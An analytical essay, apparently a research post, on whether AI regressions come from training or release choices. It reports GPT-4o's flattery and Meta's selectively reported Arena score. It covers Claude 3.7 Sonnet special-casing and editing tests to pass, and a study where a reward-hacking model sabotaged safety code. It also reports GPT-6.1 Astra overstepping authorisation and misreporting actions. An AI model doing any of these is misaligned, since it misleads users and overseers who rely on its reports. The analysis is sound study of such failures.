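It is harder to tell whether OpenAI could have shipped a *new* version that flattered less, because that depends on the other finalists. They may have shared the thumbs term and flattered nearly as much as HH, or only HH may have had it. Or they may all have had the term, with HH responding to it most strongly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention that the recipes differed slightly but don't say how, and the testers' reported complaints concern only HH.

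The training signal and the release decision may also have interacted. Without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, HH might have done worse with users in the A/B test, and OpenAI might then have released a different finalist.

### Three explanations

Early reports often blamed training alone. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) suggested that the problem came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. This explanation has good support. OpenAI admits to adding the term, and its teams reportedly concluded that liked exchanges had too much weight. GG also supports it, because two successive versions of a model with a long history of training on user preferences both flattered people. Chance differences between candidates would be less likely to produce flattery both times. OpenAI also seems to have acted on this explanation, since it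 told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on later models.

But after training, OpenAI could still choose among several finalists or keep a usable older model, GG. Staff had also told the company that something was wrong with HH, the finalist it preferred. An explanation based only on the reward term leaves out the decision to release HH, which OpenAI itself regards as a mistake. That explanation would be nearly complete only if every finalist flattered users about as much as HH and OpenAI had no serious option of keeping GG. The finalists may have been that similar, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI couldn't have kept GG when it expected users to find the update fairly subtle.

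The opposite explanation is that the release decision alone caused the flattery. On this view, the many versions differed in flattery by chance, user tests picked out an extreme one, and the reward term was incidental. This fits the report that HH stood out from the other finalists, and it would explain why offline tests looked normal, since nobody was measuring the trait that set HH apart. But it conflicts with everything OpenAI has said about the training of the update. Some part of training also had to produce the very flattering candidate, even if only through a random start. Experiments would be needed to show how large such chance differences can be, and this case provides none. GG is also hard to explain this way, unless OpenAI had chosen it in the same way a month earlier.

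The remaining possibility is that user approval affected both training and the release decision. People's ratings and side-by-side choices helped to train the candidates. Similar reactions, together with how often users came back, then favored HH in the A/B tests and outweighed the testers' doubts. The history of LUPO adds an earlier step, in which engineers kept using signals because those signals had produced a model that was popular with users. If this explanation is right, the flattering model's success in A/B tests was no coincidence, because it had already learned to win the kind of approval the tests measured.

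One objection is that the two sets of measures only partly overlap. No account lists the rate at which users return among the reward terms, so the release decision used a measure that training did not, at least directly. The measures may still be closely connected, because people at OpenAI credited the use of user signals with a large rise in daily users. One of them told the *Journal* it was "like a 'wow' bump". If training on approval also brings people back, counting returning users is a less independent check than it seems.

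It is also unproven that users preferred HH *because* it flattered them. HH was supposed to be better at science, coding and intuition, and A/B users may have liked it for those reasons while putting up with the praise. OpenAI has reported no comparison of versions that differ only in flattery, and its statement that feedback can favour agreeable answers is about users in general. However, the Model Behavior team complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, which could have made users more likely to return.

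Approval of single answers can favour a model that people dislike as a whole. This considerably weakens the objection that so many users would not have hated HH after launch if users approved of flattery. A tester who picks the warmer of two answers sees one compliment, but by the end of a weekend a regular user had seen dozens, and had also seen strangers receive the same ones. OpenAI made a related point in its first post, where it wrote that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained on X and Reddit were also not a random sample of users.

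For HH, the best-supported explanation is that user approval influenced both training and the release decision, though not necessarily equally. Training must have produced the flattery, and OpenAI launched the model despite a warning, but the choice among finalists could have contributed anything from none to most of the increase. For GG, the evidence favours training on user preferences as the cause, but it is also important that OpenAI knowingly went back to GG.

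### What records could still show

The most useful missing evidence is a sycophancy score for each finalist that OpenAI rejected. The next most useful are scores for GG and HH on the same test and the recipe of each finalist. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it may never have measured the trait in the finalists. It could still do so if it has kept their weights.

Neither reason given for GPT-4o's retirement concerns how the model came to flatter users. In its notice of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had taken over what people liked about it. The notice contains nothing about sycophancy. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials gave another reason in internal meetings, the company's difficulty in containing the model's potential for harm.

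Before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI had tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers after an outcry. OpenAI said some of them preferred its conversational style and warmth. In this case, user approval kept a finished model in service with no training involved. The company says the same feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Lawsuits may reveal more. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI that involve suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. According to Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (2026), the suits over GPT-4o accuse the company of pursuing engagement and market share at its customers' expense. If true, that would support the view that one aim guided both training and release, but this is still an allegation.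 The complaints also cover much more than HH, the April update. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are suing, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, a month before that update. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that his parents' case would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering sycophancy, user retention, child safety, health data and advertising, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The records on sycophancy and user retention could include the A/B results for the finalists and the messages in which Model Behavior discussed HH. The messages would show whether the team warned of sycophancy by name. The A/B results would show how much more users preferred HH to the other finalists, but someone would still have to test those finalists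 to learn whether they flattered people less.

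## Was the Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena trained to please voters, or picked because it did?

On 5 April 2025, nearly three weeks before OpenAI launched HH, Meta released the weights of Scout and Maverick, two models in its Llama 4 family, for anyone to download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick, the larger of the two, with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The same sentence attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

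### From second place to 32nd

The experimental version scored 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was easy to miss that this score belonged to an experimental version. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported the second place as Maverick's and then added a correction. Many people had noticed that the downloaded model behaved very differently from the one on the Arena, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. A newsletter post, Interconnects' *Llama 4*, called the advertised results fake because Meta hadn't released the model that produced them.

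Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It released more than 2,000 battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the public version to the leaderboard. In those battles, the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that users soon found the public Maverick lacked this expressive style.

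By 12 April the public version was on the leaderboard, in about 32nd place with a score near 1273. The rank exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models have almost the same score. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, so the experimental version's 144-point lead means voters would prefer it in about 70 per cent of battles between the two, leaving ties aside.

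Some of that lead came from presentation. LMArena also has a ranking that corrects for style, by estimating how much length and formatting affect votes in general and removing that effect from each model's score. On this ranking the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. That is a fairly small drop, so voters also liked either the content of the answers or something that the correction missed.

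Tone is one possible reason voters liked the model. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published the same month, LMArena used a Google model to label the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It then adjusted the ranking for tone, number of emojis, length and formatting. The experimental Maverick ranked lower than on the ordinary leaderboard, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer manner, ranked higher. Across all models, length had by far the largest effect on votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, but the number of emojis had only a tiny negative effect.

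The emojis that made the model notorious therefore may not have won it many votes. They could have come along with length and cheerfulness, either in training or in a choice between variants, which would be selection *of* a trait without selection *for* it. The evidence for this is weak, because LMArena analyzed existing battles and did not test otherwise identical answers with and without emojis. The Google model may also have counted emojis as a sign of enthusiasm, so that some of their effect was attributed to tone. The analysis also did not measure flattery, which is different from a cheerful tone.

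### Tuning, testing and reporting

The accusation that Meta gamed the leaderboard covers three practices. Meta tuned a variant for conversation, tested many variants privately on the Arena, and advertised the score of a variant it did not release. Only tuning necessarily changes a model's weights, and advertising a score changes only what the public believes about a model.

Singh and colleagues revealed the private tests after collecting about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in a single month, just before the Llama 4 launch. Google had the next most, with 10. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so a few of these variants may be misattributed. But LMArena did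 not dispute the count in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, its point-by-point rebuttal of other claims in the paper.

The 43 variants may not all have been versions of Maverick, because Meta had also built Scout and was still training a much larger model, Behemoth. Some may have been early versions that Meta never considered finished. Only versions of Maverick good enough to present under that name could have competed for the place that the experimental version took, and nobody outside Meta knows how many such versions there were.

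Selective reporting is easy to confuse with release selection because both can start from the same private tests. A company that tests ten variants, ships the one with the highest score and publishes only that score has done both. Luck may inflate that score somewhat, but the score still describes the model that people receive. Meta instead advertised the score of one model and shipped another, so a developer who chose Maverick because of the 1417 got a model that voters liked much less. The 1417 may also have been the highest score among Meta's variants, but neither Meta nor LMArena has published the other scores.

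### How much of the style came from training?

An ablation would retrain the experimental version without whatever Meta added to make it better at conversation. The public Maverick is a rough substitute for that retrained model. If the two versions share a base model, as their common name suggests, the experimental version's much heavier use of emojis must have come from post-training or from the instructions it received on the Arena.

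Under LMArena's policy of September 2025, a company may choose the system prompt for a model it enters. If Meta could do the same in April of that year, a few lines asking for enthusiasm and emojis might have produced part of the style without any training. But the public descriptions suggest more than a special prompt, since they would be an odd way to describe one. LMArena called the entry a customised model, and Meta's own materials described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to thevergetoday's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report in The Verge.

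"Optimized" is ambiguous, because a company can optimise for voters' preferences by training on them or by testing many variants and keeping the most popular. But testing could only have selected a style that some variant already had, and random differences between runs of the same training recipe are unlikely to produce a style so different that users recognised it at once. The most likely explanation is that Meta trained at least part of the style into the experimental version, probably on purpose, and that choosing among variants may have added to it.

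How much choosing the best variant added to the score depends on data that only Meta and LMArena have. If ten of the private variants were versions of Maverick tuned for conversation, and they averaged 1400, tuning would account for 127 of the 144 points between the public version (1273) and the chosen variant (1417), and the choice would account for 17. If they averaged 1330, tuning would account for 57 points and the choice for 87. The published facts fit both cases equally well. The same calculation with emojis per answer instead of scores would be closer to the trait in question.

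Luck in the voting can't have contributed much of the gap, since LMArena estimates that it adds only about 11 points to the best score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. But that estimate covers only gains from lucky votes. Choosing among variants could matter a good deal more if they really differ, and Singh and colleagues got larger gains in their simulations and live tests.

Private testing may also have influenced training, because LMArena shares conversation data from such tests with the companies. If each of the 27 variants had received the minimum of 1,000 votes set in LMArena's later rules, together they would have collected at least 27,000. Meta could have used the data to train further variants, or to decide what kinds of example answers to include in training. Choosing among early variants would then have helped shape later ones. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and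 a single month leaves little time for it, but the possibility means that the 27 variants may not have been independent attempts.

Meta has published an outline of how it trained the public version. The team first used Llama models to judge its example answers, removed more than half as too easy, and did light supervised fine-tuning on the rest. It then used reinforcement learning on harder prompts. The last stage was light direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Meta says this stage dealt with remaining problems with response quality and helped balance intelligence with conversational ability.

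The public version therefore also had some preference training. The experimental version may have had more of it, different preference data, or an extra reward term for conversation. The announcement doesn't even outline how the experimental version was trained. *The Llama 4 Herd* (January 2026), an independent compilation of public information with nearly the same title as Meta's announcement, lists only the same three stages of post-training.

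### Did the style reach the public?

Changing the release decision would have kept HH's extra flattery away from GPT-4o users, but it would have given people who downloaded Maverick a model that wrote long answers full of emojis. The experimental version had that style, and Meta released the weights of a different version.

Meta has not explained why it held back the experimental version that voters preferred. That version may never have been a serious candidate for release, or it may have been worse at something else. Meta says the biggest challenge in post-training Maverick was balancing reasoning, conversation and the handling of images and text. A version tuned heavily for conversation could therefore have become worse at the other two, and LMArena's votes might not have shown it.

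The gap in this argument is that Meta's announcement doesn't specify which version of Llama 4 its assistant used. On the day of the launch, Meta invited people to try the assistant, Meta AI, "built with Llama 4", in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. If that version was close to the experimental one, Meta did ship the style to a very large number of people, and the question of release selection would be open again. Based on what is publicly known, Maverick is a clear case of selective reporting but a poor example of a release decision giving a shipped model an unwanted trait.

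### What Meta and Yann LeCun said

Meta did not deny that the two versions differed. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with all types of custom variants, according to thevergetoday. That is a fair description of ordinary development, and LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions at the time, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Gabriel did not address the complaint that Meta had used one variant's score to promote another.

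Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded to different criticisms. He denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to services that had not yet set the models up properly. Faulty set-ups could explain some poor results in the first few days, but they are a less likely explanation for the missing emojis, since Meta had acknowledged using a separate chat version. His denial could be true and the Arena score still misleading, because a model can be trained to please voters without seeing any test questions.

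In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had improved its scores by using "different models for different benchmarks" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun said Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (quoted in Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*).

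LeCun was leaving to found his own company and criticised his new boss in the same interview, so he had little reason to be generous. But his account of the Arena score agrees with what Meta had already disclosed. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that the use of different models became known almost immediately after the launch. LeCun also used the plural "benchmarks", which implies that Meta did the same thing with results other than the Arena score. His quoted remarks describe how the team reported its results, but they don't cover how it trained the experimental version or how many alternatives it rejected.

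### A rule that favours shipping the popular version

After Singh and colleagues published their paper, LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. But it had ranked an unreleased chat version of Maverick second. Willison found the reply disappointing for another reason. He argued that if a company can enter dozens of models and publish only the best result, the site encourages it to game the ranking, and the public never learns how the other models did. LMArena thinks it is good to help companies identify their best models.

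LMArena repeated in its September 2025 policy that the leaderboard will list only publicly available models. If voters tested a model before its release, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but not for a style that voters reliably enjoy.

Enforcing the rule would prevent another mismatch like the one between Maverick's score and its public weights. Meta would have had to either give up the score of 1417 or release the version with the emojis. The rule would also give companies a stronger reason to release whichever variant voters like most, because they could no longer advertise its score without releasing it.

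## Which other regressions came from training, from the release decision or from neither?

OpenAI has not published any experiments supporting its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery. A year later, it disclosed more about another trait, its GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign of the habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff searched its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't look alarming, and no sharp drop in a test score had drawn attention to the habit.

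GPT-5.4, which was out by March 2026, used the words much more often, and this time staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per answer in Nerdy answers as in others.

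That narrowed the search but didn't yet show that training was a cause. A model told to be playful may mention goblins even if training never rewarded it for doing so, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the habit. But the words had become more common from one release to the next, so staff suspected that training was amplifying them.

They then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to go through answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither. The reward term meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI hasn't published how much higher the scores were.

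The comparison also doesn't show that the word itself earned the reward. Answers with goblins in them may have been more playful throughout, in which case the goblins merely came along with the playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Training is responsible either way. The difference matters for the repair, because a term that rewards whimsy in general will encourage other whimsical words once the goblins are gone. OpenAI did find a whole family of them, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

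The strongest evidence comes from staff tracking how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the model earned the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present. A fixed prompt can't explain a rate that rises during training. The rate without the prompt could rise too because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, and nothing built into gradient descent confines a change to one kind.

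OpenAI's account doesn't establish why the model first mentioned goblins. Reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model already writes sometimes. Some users say they noticed goblins as early as April 2025, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The Nerdy reward may therefore have amplified an existing quirk instead of creating one.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

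GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to training on answers written by an earlier model. Some of the answers that earned that model a reward for playfulness mentioned goblins, so it began to mention them more often. OpenAI then included some of the model's answers in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the next model learned the habit without needing a reward for it. Staff found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

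A small amount of reused text can have a large effect. Suppose that an old model uses a creature word in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary answers and in 78 of every 1,000 Nerdy ones. The rates are invented, but the ratio between them follows from OpenAI's figures. If Nerdy answers make up 5 per cent of the examples for the next model and ordinary answers the rest, the average rate in the examples is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 78 = 4.85 per 1,000

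A model that learned this average would use creature words nearly five times as often in ordinary conversation as the old one did. The effect would be smaller if every Nerdy example kept its Nerdy prompt, because the model could then learn to associate the words with that prompt. OpenAI doesn't say which answers it reused or whether it kept the prompts.

Reused answers may not be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins, so its own reinforcement learning may also have included the Nerdy reward, even though the finished product had no Nerdy option. To separate the two possible causes, OpenAI would have to train one version with the reward but without the creature-word examples, and another with the examples but without the reward. OpenAI reports that it instead both removed the reward and filtered the examples. This was a sensible repair,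 but if a later model is free of goblins, it won't be clear which step worked.

Staff noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI released the model with an instruction against them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction listed six creatures by name, banned other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and appeared twice in the same prompt. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, so anyone with Codex could compare the same weights with and without it. Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March similarly made goblins rarer in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT responses, although nobody had retrained the model.

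The evidence that training caused the goblins is very strong, even without a published ablation. OpenAI identified a particular reward term, showed that it favoured the words, and watched the words spread during training. We can be only moderately confident about how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through reused answers. OpenAI released the models with a harmless and well-known quirk, but nothing suggests that it picked any of them over a rival candidate because of that quirk.

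### Code written to pass the tests

A more harmful habit appeared in models that write software. During reinforcement learning, a coding model's reward often depends on whether its code passes a set of automated tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests try three lists. The model can write a real sorting function, or it can write code that recognises those three lists and returns the expected answers, which programmers call special-casing. The second function can't sort any other list, but both pass every test and earn the same reward.

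When Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked as a coding agent, it sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests themselves. It usually did so after several attempts at a general solution had failed, and it often noted the special case in a code comment. Anthropic described this behavior in the model's system card, the safety document it published with the model in February 2025. It attributed the behavior to reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, during reinforcement learning.

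It makes sense that the habit appeared mostly after failures. In the invented figures below, passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the expected reward equals the chance of passing. The last column shows the expected reward with a check that catches 80 per cent of special-casing and cancels its reward.

| Task | Honest attempt | Special-casing, no check | Special-casing, with check |
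|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Without the check, special-casing always earns more reward than honest work, but the gain is only 0.05 on an easy task and 0.90 on a very hard one. Training therefore encourages special-casing most where the model is unlikely to solve the problem. With the check, honest work earns more on the easy and moderate tasks, while special-casing still earns more on the hardest. A fairly good check can thus make special-casing rarer without eliminating it. A developer can also leave very hard tasks out of training, but this leaves fewer tasks from which the model might learn something new.

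In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that hard-coding of test answers had fallen by an average of 67 per cent in Opus 4 and 69 per cent in Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had worked on making its training tasks harder to exploit, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that work because the models also differ in many other ways. The new models responded much better to a simple instruction not to cheat, which had often failed with the older one, so part of the gain may reflect a better grasp of instructions.

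Anthropic researchers later tested what such rewards can do under more controlled conditions. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where it could cheat. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to help with a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

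The experiment was artificial, since the researchers supplied the ideas for cheating, and it doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had any such wider problem. But, as with the goblins, a habit rewarded in one setting affected behaviour elsewhere. The change of prompt also shows that the size of this effect can depend on details of the training other than the reward.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing came from training, and this conclusion is about as certain as the one about the goblins. Anthropic says so, and the incentive is clear, since a test that checks three lists rewards code that handles only those three. Anthropic knew about the special-casing at launch and could have delayed the release, but it has not described another candidate that was equally good at coding and special-cased less.

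### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI withheld the finished model because it had found unwanted traits in it, whereas the goblins and the special-casing had reached the public even though the developers knew about them.

The model showed two such traits in OpenAI's tests. It went beyond what users had authorised without checking back with them, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's safety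 standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more mildly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave no figures in its public explanation, so it is hard to judge how large the regression was.

It is also unclear where the traits came from. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in "laziness", meaning it gave up less often on hard tasks. The same training may have caused both this improvement and the unwanted traits. A model that has learned to keep going will more often reach a point where the only way forward is one that nobody approved, and if its reward depends on appearing to have finished, training also encourages it to leave problems out of its report. Jain did say that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, but that could mean many things. OpenAI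 named a reward term as a cause of the goblins but hasn't named one here, so this explanation is a guess.

The effect of the release decision is much clearer. If OpenAI had judged the model only on how well it finished difficult tasks, it would probably have released it in October, and users would have received a model that overstepped and misreported more than GPT-6 Astra, which they kept instead. We can be highly confident that release selection worked against a trait here, although OpenAI also had other reasons for caution that month. It had just disclosed several incidents in which its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away.

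A developer can still use a model it holds back to build later ones. OpenAI planned to keep the base for more reinforcement learning and use the result in later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The article refers to the "base architecture", which could mean the trained weights or only the design of the network. The design alone would not carry over the traits, and a successor could also avoid them if OpenAI kept weights from before the faulty stage of training. If OpenAI continued from the finished model, the successor would start with the traits, and further training would have to remove them.

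The decision also didn't cover every model with the same version number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. OpenAI had less time for new training than those dates suggest, because it had paused training its most capable systems and only recently resumed, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted at the launch.

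GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have kept some of the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's safety document for the new models. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this habit. Honest reporting was one of the two things on which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, so OpenAI released a model still worse in that respect than the one it replaced.

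This doesn't make the earlier decision pointless. GPT-6.2 Astra may be far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI held back, but the findings that Mowshowitz lists compare it only with GPT-6 Astra. It may also have met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed. Or OpenAI may have accepted a similar fault the second time because the model was more useful or safeguards had improved. Scores for all three models on the same tests would settle which of these happened.

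Early reactions suggest that overstepping hasn't gone away either. A week and a half after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model often went beyond its task and was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. He is a severe critic who had already called GPT-6 Astra misaligned, and his complaints are not measurements. But if he is right about the graders, training is the likely source, since a model usually learns to get high ratings from graders by being rewarded for them.

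### No clear case of release selection alone

There is no public record of a release decision alone exposing users to an unwanted trait. In a clear example, a company would train several candidates from the same recipe, without rewarding the trait, and then release one that happened to have much more of it than the others. GPT-4o's flattery comes closest, but OpenAI had also changed the training signals. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision involved release selection without any training, but it kept traits from reaching the public.

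Such cases may still exist, because an unlucky choice between similar candidates would look to outsiders like any other update that made a model slightly worse. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that the mechanism is rare, but it is a better reason not to cite release selection as the known cause of any particular regression.

### The same weights, worse answers

Some regressions come from neither training nor the release decision, because the company is still running the same model with the same weights. Faults in the software that runs a model can change its behavior, and so can new instructions alone, as OpenAI's quick fix to GPT-4o's system prompt showed.

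Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies to users' posts. On 8 July 2025, the account began to praise Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the bot had faulty instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The last two instructions would tend to make the bot write like an extremist when it replied to one.

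xAI said it had found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation of a prompt is far cheaper than one of a training signal, because the developer can delete a line and ask the same question again within seconds. It also gives a cleaner answer, since every weight stays the same. The instructions deserve high confidence as the cause of the sudden change. It is less certain that training played no part, because xAI didn't publish the experiments, and another model might have refused to follow the same instructions so far. Training may have made Grok unusually easy to push in this direction, but a vulnerability of that kind doesn't explain why the posts began that day.

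Faults in the software that runs a model can be harder to recognise, because they may look like a gradual decline. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and chose poorer responses more often than it should have.

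The last of these is the easiest to mistake for a trait of the model. To write an answer, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software then picks one. Suppose the weights give the right word a probability of 90 per cent and a poor one 1 per cent. If a bug sometimes removes the right word from the options, the poor one will appear far more often than it should, and the model will seem to have become careless even though its weights haven't changed.

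Users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. The company denied this in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't fully verify the denial, but the incident log offers some support for the company's explanation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the second bug also affected Claude Opus 3, a model from early 2024. New training for the latest models would not have made Opus 3 worse in the same weeks, but a fault in shared servers easily could have. It is very likely that neither training nor the release decision caused this regression, though that conclusion relies mostly on the company's own investigation.

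Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users' complaints didn't match because three product changes had affected different groups at different times. One of the changes shows how a small bug can look like a trait. On 26 March Anthropic began to delete Claude's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. The software should have done this once, but it did it at every turn for the rest of the session, which, according to the postmortem quoted in Willison (2026), "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive".

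Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the problem did not affect the API, Anthropic's direct connection for other companies' software, and InfoQ adds that the model's weights were also unaffected. The API therefore served as a control, since any customer who used both products could have put the same question to each and seen the forgetfulness in only one. Someone who had used only the affected version of Claude might reasonably have blamed a careless reward term or a bad choice of model.

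## How far can choosing among finished models move a trait, compared with training on the same signal?

No developer has published trait scores for the candidates it rejected, so the documented cases can't show how far a release decision moves a trait. Arithmetic and laboratory experiments suggest that picking the most extreme of a few dozen similar models moves a trait by about two standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a candidate and the average candidate. Training on the same signal can usually move the trait further, mainly because it acts on differences between single answers, which are larger than differences between models, and can do so many times.

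### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a company trains several candidate models from one recipe, so that they differ only by chance. Scores that depend on many small random differences tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most candidates near the average. The table shows how far above the average the top candidate typically scores, and how much information the choice can carry.

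| Number of candidates (N) | Expected lead of the highest, in standard deviations | Most information in the choice, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 19.9 |

The first ten candidates give a lead of 1.54 standard deviations, and the next 990 add only 1.70. Researchers often approximate the lead for N candidates as √(2 ln N), which is accurate only when N is very large. Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 launch, and for that number the approximation gives 2.57 instead of 2.00.

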